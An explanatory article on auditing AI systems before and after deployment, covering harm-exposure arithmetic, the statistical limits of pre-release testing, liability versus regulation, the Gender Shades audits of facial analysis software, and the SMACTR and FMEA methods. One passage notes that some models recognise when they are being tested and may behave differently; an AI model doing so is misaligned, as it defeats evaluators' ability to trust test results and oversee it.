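# Audits of AI systems before and after deployment, and how far each can prevent harm

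## What an audit of an AI system is, and why its timing matters

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination of the system, or of how its developer built it, against stated standards, by people separate from the team that built it. The practice comes from older fields such as accounting, where auditors check company books, and medical devices, where makers must keep design records that an inspector can check. In a well-known early AI audit, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported racial bias against defendants of color (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

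Courts were already using COMPAS on defendants when ProPublica examined it, and most outside auditors of AI have also examined systems already in use. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, objected that such audits tend to come after the harm, and proposed that companies audit their own systems during development. The strength of their case varies by system. It depends on how long a fault lasts after release, how much testing beforehand can reveal, and whether expecting a later audit makes a developer more careful.

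### What separates an audit from a test

Raji and colleagues start from the definition of a software audit used by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers: "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to rules, plans and specifications. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add in *AI auditing* that an evaluation is an audit only if it has a specific target, a stated expectation of that target, and some bearing on a consequential judgement. Their survey of the research literature excluded studies that measured fairness or safety in the abstract.

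A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it produces only a score. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants for interview. Those figures are a test result. They become part of an audit when someone compares them with a standard such as the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The ratio here is 70%, so the tool fails, and the auditor still has to tell someone who can change it. Birhane and colleagues describe the same process in four stages: auditors decide which harm to look for, choose the standard, take the measurements and bring the results to people who might act on them.

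Good scores can also mislead when people treat a result about one component as a finding about the whole system or company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company guards the model so poorly that a thief could copy it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of the most capable ("frontier") systems to examine security practices, computing hardware and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the models.

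### Who audits, and at what point

In an internal audit, employees of the developer who are not on the product team examine the system. In an external audit, people outside the developer examine it, with or without the developer's cooperation. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the developer, so they count an outside firm hired by the developer as internal. Verma and colleagues call such a firm external, which is the more common usage.

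External auditors are more independent than internal ones but see less of the system. In 2020 Raji and colleagues wrote that outsiders could see only a system's outputs, for example by sending it queries over the internet, while the training data and the intermediate versions of the model stayed secret. Employees can see all of that and can interview the engineers. But Raji and colleagues concede that employees share an interest with the company they are examining, and Verma and colleagues add that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside. To avoid this trade-off, Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors deep access under strict confidentiality. Developers who grant such access today usually do so through one-off contracts, and they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the public gets to read.

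Release means making a system available to people outside the developer. Companies often use a system internally first, and this internal deployment can cause harm even if the system is never released. An audit that finishes before release may still come after the first real use.

A pre-deployment audit ends before anyone uses the system on the people it will affect. A post-hoc audit examines a system already in use, or an incident that has already happened. Birhane and colleagues place *in media res* audits between these two, while a developer is still redesigning a system and trying it out on a restricted scale. Continuous audits consist of repeated or automated checks for as long as the system is in use. They are useful because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and users change their habits, so an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or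 weeks", as Brundage and colleagues put it. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get a periodic in-depth review, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change quickly.

### The argument that later audits come too late

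The case for auditing during development runs in four steps.

1. Outsiders can usually examine a system only once it is public.
2. By then the system is already affecting people.
3. Whatever the outsiders find, they therefore find after harm has begun.
4. Only an audit during development can change or cancel the system before it reaches anyone.

The first step described common practice fairly in 2020 and still does. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. But this is a custom, which a law or a contract can change. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for independent organisations called notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems, including biometric ones, before they go on the market.

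The third step follows less strictly from the second than it seems to, because a system can be in use for some time before it hurts anyone. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2003) distinguishes between legal intervention before an act, after the act but before any harm, and after the harm. A city can fine a hotel that has no sprinklers even if no fire has broken out. Similarly, an outside auditor may find a fault in a released system before anyone runs into it. This is more likely with rare faults than with common ones, since a common fault hurts people soon after release.

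An audit during development prevents harm only if somebody with the authority to delay or cancel the product acts on its findings. Raji and colleagues say an internal audit can inform a decision to abandon a product, which leaves that decision with management.

An audit after deployment can prevent harm, rather than only document it, if it leads someone to fix a fault that would have kept doing damage. How much harm it prevents depends on how much damage the fault would still have done. Such an audit does come too late for people the system has already harmed, although it may give them evidence with which to seek compensation.

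### How much harm comes before the correction

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

harmful events before correction = uses per day × failure rate × days until someone finds and fixes the fault

Suppose people use a system 10 million times a day and it fails harmfully once in every 100,000 uses, causing 100 harmful events a day. If the developer takes 30 days after deployment to find and fix the fault, 3,000 harmful events occur before the fix. If the fault remained for a year, there would be 36,500. An audit that leads to a fix on day 30 therefore prevents about 92% of the year's harm, but not the 8% that occurs before the fix.

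Lowering any factor in the formula reduces the harm. If a developer opens the system to only 1% of its users for those 30 days, the toll falls from 3,000 to 30, provided that the developer still finds the fault in the same time. It may take longer, because fewer users make fewer complaints. Monitoring shortens the time to discovery, but finding a fault early prevents little harm if the fix takes months or nobody is obliged to make one.

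The estimate assumes steady use, a constant failure rate, failures of roughly equal severity, and a correction that stops the harm completely. A constant failure rate is a poor assumption when people are trying to make the system fail, because one of them may publish a method that works and thousands may copy it. Equal severity is an even worse assumption where a single failure could be catastrophic. If the first failure is the one that matters, an audit after it can only record the harm, and the strong claim holds.

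### What tests before release can miss

None of this would matter much if testing before release reliably found the faults. For rare faults it does not, and the reason is arithmetic. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to learn it, so that they would stop treating a technique as safe merely because nothing had gone wrong so far. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

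For the system in the example, ten thousand tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily, as many as the earlier calculation gave for a month. The fault in the example is thirty times rarer than the bound, so ten thousand tests have only about a 10% chance of showing it, while the first day of public use produces about 100 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault before release, the developer would need about 300,000 tests.

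In practice, the gap between testing and use is wider than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets for language models at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day once the models are in use.

The rule of three holds only if each test is an independent, representative draw from the uses the system will meet in practice. Ten thousand variations on one question count as far fewer than ten thousand independent tests, and engineers' test questions may differ from what the public types. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If this changes their behaviour, no number of clean results supports a bound on failures in ordinary use. Unrepresentative tests can still be useful, because testers who hunt for failures may find in an afternoon a fault that random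 sampling would miss for weeks. However, their results give no direct estimate of how often the fault will occur.

Jones and colleagues used a small test set to forecast a model's worst behaviour over a much larger set of queries. The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed, whereas their method estimates the probability that each query will produce the harmful output on a given attempt. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may produce that output once in a thousand attempts. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to the score −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within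 a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of forecasts for the worst single query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and it can forecast only behaviour that somebody thought to measure.

No statistical method removes that last limit. The usual response is foresight analysis, a systematic attempt to list the ways a planned system could cause harm before anyone uses it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that very elaborate lists of risks still cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only through use, and that legal and policy scholars have paid comparatively little attention to what should happen after harm occurs. Such harms are a good reason to keep auditing systems after deployment, but a weaker reason to skip earlier audits, since many faults are neither rare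 nor hard to imagine.

### Whether the prospect of a later audit prevents harm

The prospect of a post-hoc audit may also prevent harm, because a developer that expects outsiders to examine its product, or expects their findings to be used in a lawsuit, has a reason to take more care before release. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point to a few cases in which companies changed their practices to avoid bad publicity, regulators or litigation, and to police forecasting systems that were ended or changed after audits found racial disparities. These are mostly reactions to a finding, so they are weaker evidence of this effect than cases in which a developer took care in advance because it feared one. Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies and looked at audits in six other fields, concluded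 that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want, and a developer that knows this has less reason to fear an audit.

Economists have studied the same problem for accidents in general. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes a party pay after it has caused harm, while regulation sets rules beforehand. Which is better depends on four conditions.

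The first factor in Shavell's list is knowledge of the risk. Liability works better when the party creating a risk understands it better than the authorities do, because that party can fit its precautions to what it knows. A rule set in advance works better when the authorities know more, for example when they have learned that an insecticide causes cancer and its users have not. AI developers hold most of the information about their own systems, which favours liability. But if a developer underestimates the danger, the threat of a later penalty will be too weak.

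Limited ability to pay is often a reason to penalize a risky act itself rather than rely on liability for the harm. Shavell's later work gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and carries a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth its risk. Liability will deter this person only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50. A certain penalty for the act itself will deter him if he has as little as 50. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay for the harm it does judgment-proof. One remedy, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses for frontier AI, is compulsory insurance. The insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, so the developer pays for the expected losses in advance.

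The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters for the same reason. Victims may not know what hurt them, or each may have lost too little to sue. Shavell had pollution and health risks in mind, but Raji and colleagues describe much the same difficulty with AI, where problems in a system already in use can be hard or impossible to trace to their source. Administrative cost, the last condition, tends to favour liability, because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas an inspector must check every product. But prevention is sometimes cheaper. For example, a fence around a reservoir costs less than guards who try to catch polluters.

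Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put two of these conditions into a formula. Let *x* be what a party spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the party minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A party with assets *y*, which faces a lawsuit with probability *q*, will instead minimise

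*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

It takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*.

Suppose each of the 3,000 failures in the earlier example costs its victim $1,000, or $3 million in all, and a $1 million check before release would have prevented every one. The check is worth making, but if only one victim in ten sues, the developer expects to pay $300,000 and saves money by skipping it. Outside auditors who trace such failures and publish them can raise the share of victims who sue. Once the developer expects that share to exceed one third, the check costs less than the expected damages, so the prospect of a later audit prevents the harm. This does not work if the developer has only $500,000, however good the auditors are, because it cannot pay more than that in damages.

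Shavell's model generally favours using regulation and liability together. Regulators who know little about individual firms must set one standard for all of them, which will be too lax for the most dangerous. Liability then gives those firms a reason to do more than the standard requires, and the standard can be lower than it would have to be without liability. The exception is when lawsuits are so unlikely, or firms' assets so small, that liability leads no firm to do more than the standard requires. Prevention then depends entirely on regulation applied before the harm occurs.

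## Audits of facial analysis software already on sale

A developer with little reason to fear a lawsuit may still fear bad publicity. Software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph of the face is a good test of publicity's effect, because researchers examined the same products before and after publicly naming their makers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported the first tests, run in April and May 2017 on three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, but the audit needed only the access of an ordinary customer.

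These products classify faces and do not identify people. A sex classifier takes one photograph and returns the label "male" or "female". Identification software compares a photograph with stored faces and returns possible matches, for example when police search for a suspect. A false match can send police to the wrong person, whereas any harm from a wrong label depends on how a customer uses it. Good results on one task are weak evidence about performance on the other.

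### How the 2018 audit found the gap

Buolamwini and Gebru found that the face collections researchers then used for testing consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of the subjects in one and 86.2% in another. They therefore built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

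Overall, Microsoft's product labelled 93.7% of the faces correctly, Face++'s 90.0% and IBM's 87.9%. But when Buolamwini and Gebru split the results by both skin type and sex, every product did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% for Microsoft's to 34.7% for IBM's. No product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. The paper's abstract gives 34.7% and 0.8% side by side, but the first figure is IBM's and the second is Face++'s. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%.

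An overall score is an average weighted by each group's share of the test set, which is how such a large gap can escape notice. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects, darker-skinned men 16.0%, lighter-skinned women 20.2% and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If IBM's error rates for the four groups had been the same there, its overall error rate would have been

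0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%

On the parliamentarians it was 12.1%.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so photo quality might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because these were of comparable resolution and the members had a wide range of skin types. In this group, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

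The companies could have found this fault before selling their software. Even at Microsoft's error rate, the lowest of the three, a random sample of 20 darker-skinned women would have had a better than 99% chance of producing at least one error. Many tests before release miss faults because they are rare, but these errors were common among darker-skinned women. The companies only had to include enough of these women in their tests and report their results separately.

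### Notice, publication and retest

The auditors borrowed their procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the maker privately before they publish. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper to all three companies, with the company names left out. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference on February 24. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, just before her presentation. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

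For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company. They added two companies: Amazon, which was promoting its facial recognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit. The table gives the error rates.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
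|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors at all on lighter-skinned men.

### Whether the audit caused the improvement

The table doesn't show how much of the improvement the audit caused. Measuring that would mean subtracting the improvement at Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not cover, from the improvement at the three companies it did cover, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 50% that year, it fell by almost 19 percentage points without an audit, slightly more than IBM's did with one, and the whole industry might have been improving anyway. If Amazon's rate was 31% all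 along, the audit would seem to have caused the improvement at the other three companies. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can draw no conclusion about how fast Amazon and Kairos improved.

Five companies are also a small sample, and nobody assigned them at random. Kairos had followed the first audit closely enough to respond to it, so it is a poor example of a company the audit didn't affect. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, but this proves little because the rates for lighter-skinned men were already below 1% and could hardly fall further.

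The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably at least sped up the work. For Face++, the evidence is mainly timing. It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from publicity, because IBM's update appeared only two weeks after the newspaper report. IBM had presumably started work after the private notice, knowing that publication would follow.

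The retest had the one advantage of using the same photographs. Audits of social media feeds rarely have anything so stable to compare. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that even audits begun a few days apart may reach different findings because the popular videos have changed.

### What the audit could still prevent

The audit came too late for people whom the older versions had already mislabelled. Buolamwini and Gebru submitted their own photographs and had no record of what customers had submitted, so they could not count the earlier errors or identify the people affected. But the products stayed on sale, and the new versions made far fewer errors on the benchmark. If the audit caused part of that improvement, it prevented errors for later customers. How much harm this prevented is unknown, because neither paper measured what customers did with the labels.

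The auditors caused much of the delay. They took more than seven months after their tests to notify the companies, longer than any of the three companies then took to release a new version. Under the exposure formula, notifying the companies a month sooner would reduce exposure as much as completing the repair a month faster.

Auditors who can see an organisation's records can do more for people already harmed. Verma and colleagues describe how DUO, a Dutch agency, used a simple risk profile when checking student grants from 2012 to 2023. DUO gave its data and documentation to outside auditors, who found that the profile was discriminatory, and the people affected obtained redress.

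### What outsiders could not see

None of the three companies described its training data or reported results on existing benchmarks for the task. Buolamwini and Gebru could therefore show that the products failed on darker-skinned women but could only suggest why. They wrote that skin colour itself might not be the whole cause, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. They also had no access to the intermediate models, which might have shown when the gap arose.

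IBM and Microsoft implied that they had repaired their software by training it on more varied data, but they didn't say exactly what they had added. Collecting such data can also do harm. IBM built a facial recognition dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the website Flickr, without the consent of the people pictured.

Raji and Buolamwini also could not see how customers used the software, which affects what an error rate means. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own reconstruction of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors had counted every answer. A customer's experience would be closer to IBM's figure if they discarded uncertain answers, and closer to the auditors' figure if they kept them.

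What customers do with the results of identification software can matter more than its accuracy, but testing the software alone can't reveal how they will use those results. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police who treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

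Partial access may not be enough to audit a system properly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined code that the social network X had published, but X had left out its ranking models and the settings of the live system, so the findings apply only to the published code. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of systems that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as anonymising the data, could make even a simple comparison between groups unreliable. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, points to a legal route to data, in which individuals demand what a company holds about them and researchers combine what they receive.

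Companies can also respond to an audit by limiting public access to their products, as IBM and Kairos did after researchers audited theirs, according to *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020).

### Whether companies fix only what the benchmark measures

A company that knows how auditors will test its product can raise its score without improving the product much. Withholding the photographs only partly prevented this, because the 2018 paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the benchmark, as IBM did.

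*Saving Face* tested for this in October 2019 with a new set of celebrity photographs. Microsoft's and Amazon's products now showed only tiny gaps between groups in sex classification, so their good results extended beyond the parliamentarians' portraits. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered, still had a gap of 19.1 percentage points on this task, even though celebrities might make an easy test because their pictures are common in face datasets.

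Amazon's result also strengthens the case that audits cause improvements. In August 2018, its product mislabelled nearly a third of the darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini published that figure in 2019, and by October the gap had almost closed. The photographs were different, so the comparison is loose, but Amazon's results came to resemble Microsoft's after auditors named it too.

The results for age support the objection. When the same products estimated the celebrities' ages, Microsoft's and Amazon's accuracy differed between groups by about 29 points. The companies appear to have fixed the fault that auditors had publicised but left a large gap in a closely related task. But nobody had measured the age gap in 2018, so it may have been even larger then. It is fair to defend a single narrow audit on the grounds that it directs a company's effort to the most serious fault, but a good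 result covers only the task that the auditors tested.

The gaps in face matching have lasted much longer. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated 189 algorithms, including for one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persist in NIST's latest one-to-one results.

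### Whether published audits still change products

Some companies responded to the criticism by withdrawing from a market. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had passed a law. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, but the immediate trigger was the wave of protests for racial equality in the United States. Twitter also stopped using an image-cropping program for most previews after outside scrutiny, which Verma and colleagues count as a success. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an opinion piece, takes the opposite view of audits in general, arguing that a company can acknowledge a finding, carry on as before and use the audit as proof of diligence. It mainly criticizes audits by firms that the company hires, unlike *Gender Shades*,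 which nobody hired Buolamwini and Gebru to carry out.

In British policing, a known fault in facial recognition software lasted for years. Police have been able to search a national database by face since 2014, and Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that they ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, tested an updated version of the search software in 2022 and found more false positives for women than for men, as well as differences by race. It later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software police were using at the time (NPL, 2025). In a limited set of circumstances, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK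 ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* announces a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. Measures to address the bias were already under way when the regulator complained, so publicity alone does not explain them. But the Home Office had held evidence of uneven errors for about three years.

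A legal obligation can make a company act, but the company may do only what the obligation requires. In 2022, after journalists, civil rights auditors and academics had shown bias in how Meta delivers ads, Meta reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. It agreed to keep the mix of people who see an ad close to the mix of people eligible to see it. If women made up half of the eligible audience but received 60% of an ad's displays, the difference would be 10 percentage points. Meta pays the outside firm that checks its compliance and supplies the figures the firm uses.

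In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested the result by buying 36 pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. In all 18 pairs measured by race, the difference was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. However, the settlement counts how many times an ad is displayed, not how many different people it reaches. Ads with the correction reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more.

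Meta had also voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues compared the categories by running one hair-product ad under different labels. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the correction, 43–44% (close to the target) when it was labelled as a housing ad, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

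## The 2020 proposal to audit AI systems during development

The auditors of facial analysis software could show that the products failed on darker-skinned women, but they could not see why or keep a faulty version off the market. Two of them, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Timnit Gebru, helped write the 2020 proposal for audits during development, with colleagues from Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. Raji and colleagues call their method SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents that record parts of the work), testing and reflection. They describe such an audit as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which fits poorly with a product team that works in short, fast cycles.

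### The five stages

The paper illustrates the method with Company X, an invented consultancy that builds AI systems for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Its internal auditors check each project against these principles. One client, also invented, runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to some that real agencies have used.

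The table lists the main documents. They include a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to list and rank possible failures, as well as model cards and datasheets, which describe a model and its data.

| Stage | What the product team provides | What the auditors produce | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Project plan and statement of principles | Ethical review and social impact assessment | Which possible harms to investigate |
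| Mapping | Interviews and existing records | Map of the people involved, interview notes and a first FMEA | What to test first |
| Artifact collection | Model cards and datasheets | Checklist of documents | Whether the review can begin |
| Testing | Access to the system | Test results and a chart of risks | Which risks matter most |
| Reflection | Help with a plan to fix the problems | Final risk analysis, design history file and summary report | Whether to launch, change or cancel the product |

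During scoping, the auditors read the project plan, look at how similar systems have worked elsewhere and ask who could be hurt. They do little with the software itself at this stage. An ethics board also reviews the project, and Raji and colleagues want it to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups because developers often can't see their own assumptions. The worst expected outcome for the photo booth is an excluded or dissatisfied customer, while a mistake by the screening tool could break up a family or lead to a child's death.

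In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who is responsible for what and interview the engineers and managers. Decisions that each made sense on their own can still combine badly, and no single engineer may be in a position to notice. Interviews can also uncover value judgements behind a technical setting. If the screening tool flags many families, false alarms will overwhelm staff and may lead to separating families that could have recovered. If it flags fewer, it will miss more children in danger. Measuring accuracy can't show which mistake is worse, so the auditors ask who chose the balance and why. At this stage, the auditors of the booth also notice that a smile detector may not respond to autistic people, or to people whose culture treats photographs as formal occasions.

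The auditors then collect documents and check them against a list. They can write any missing documents themselves or require the product team to do so. They use the booth's model card to identify a possible misuse, in which a customer treats smiles as a measure of happiness. The booth's smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger. The auditors can tell from this, without running the detector, that it may work less well on older faces.

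Most of the testing comes next, including adversarial testing, in which the auditors look for inputs that make a system fail. They show the smile detector faces chosen to confuse it, and in the example it does worse on groups that were rare in its training data. They give the screening tool a wide range of profiles to learn whether it associates abuse with race or poverty. Both projects also raise privacy concerns, since the screening tool uses children's records and the smile detector uses images of faces.

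In the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on what to change. Company X can retrain the smile detector on more varied photographs, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and tell customers how it stores their pictures. With those changes, the booth can go ahead. Because the screening tool's use is so dangerous, Company X may pause or cancel it if the team can't make the necessary changes.

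Raji and colleagues do not specify how equal the results must be before the booth is fair enough to launch. They note that safety engineers usually set a level of risk below which they will tolerate a hazard, and suggest that people working on AI ethics could develop something similar. Without a threshold, "fairness" is a weak standard for an audit, because two competent auditors could look at the same error rates and disagree about whether the booth had passed.

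### How FMEA ranks possible failures

FMEA is one form of foresight analysis. According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the US military set out the method in 1949 and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps. Engineers list everything a product has to do and ask how each function could go wrong. For each failure they write down the effect, the cause and any existing means of catching it. They then give it three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

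risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The team starts with the failures that have the highest numbers, and repeats the analysis as the product changes.

The scores in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose the photo booth ignores some people's smiles. That is annoying and unfair but injures nobody, so severity gets a 4. It happens often, so occurrence gets a 7. A customer whose smile has no effect will probably walk away without complaining, so difficulty of detection gets an 8. The risk priority number is 4 × 7 × 8 = 224. Better training data might lower occurrence to 3, which would reduce the number to 96. A button for reporting problems might leave occurrence at 7 but lower difficulty of detection to 3, which would reduce the number to 84. The second change gives the lower number even though the booth ignores as many smiles as before, so the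 team would still have to act on the complaints.

The detection scale has to give higher scores to failures that are harder to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the reverse, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected. Multiplying by that score would make a failure look more urgent the easier it was to catch. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids this problem by scoring "lack of detectability".

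Multiplying the scores causes a more serious problem. Suppose the screening tool very occasionally loses the record of a child in mortal danger. Severity is 10, occurrence is 2, and staff will usually notice the missing record, so difficulty of detection is 3. The risk priority number is 60, about a quarter of the booth's. If Company X ranked the two failures together, it would fix the booth's problem with smiles before the lost records.

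This happens because the scores are ranks, which give only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. Suppose we replace the ranks with amounts. If an ignored smile does $1 of harm, happens once in 20 photographs, and goes unnoticed 80% of the time, the expected harm is 4 cents per photograph. Suppose also, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a child's death counts as $10 million. If the tool causes such a death by losing a record once in 100,000 uses, and staff fail to notice the lost record 20% of the time, the expected harm is $20 per use, or 500 times the booth's.

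The scoring compresses differences in frequency as it does differences in severity. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* assigns the lowest occurrence score to failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases and the highest to failures in more than 5%. Failures with the highest score are therefore at least 500 times as frequent as those with the lowest, but on a ten-point scale their risk priority number is only ten times as high.

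The scores are also partly guesswork. If one assessor scores the booth one point lower than the original on every scale, and another scores it one point higher, the products are 3 × 6 × 7 = 126 and 5 × 8 × 9 = 360. Differences of that size can easily reorder a list.

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapt SMACTR for hospitals and warn against reading the risk priority number as a measure of safety. They recommend using it only to compare risks. But in the example of the lost record, the comparison itself goes wrong. They also recommend that auditors name in advance the outcomes that must never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb. This would help more, because the death of a child would then get attention whatever its score.

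Raji and colleagues use FMEA to find failures and choose what to test, but they summarize the results in a simpler chart that combines likelihood and severity into a rating of high, mid or low. This avoids the false precision of a number such as 224. The chart doesn't settle how to rate a failure that is fatal but rare, so a company would need its own rule. The likelihood estimates are also unreliable, because the auditors base them on adversarial tests, which don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

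### What the documents are for

A model card states what a model is for, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet explains who collected a dataset and how, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it, and whether the data describes people. The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish a sheet of operating limits and test results for each component.

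The design history file is much larger. US law requires medical device makers to keep one to record each stage of design and the risks they considered. Raji and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI that would gather all the documents from the audit, so a later reader could reconstruct the main decisions.

These records can help prevent a failure or explain one afterwards. Suppose a school wants to use the booth's smile detector to measure whether pupils are happy. A good model card would list this as a misuse. If the school went ahead anyway, the card would show that the developer had foreseen the problem. An auditor with a complete design history file for the facial analysis products could have checked whether the developers had ever tested darker-skinned women separately, and in which version the gap appeared.

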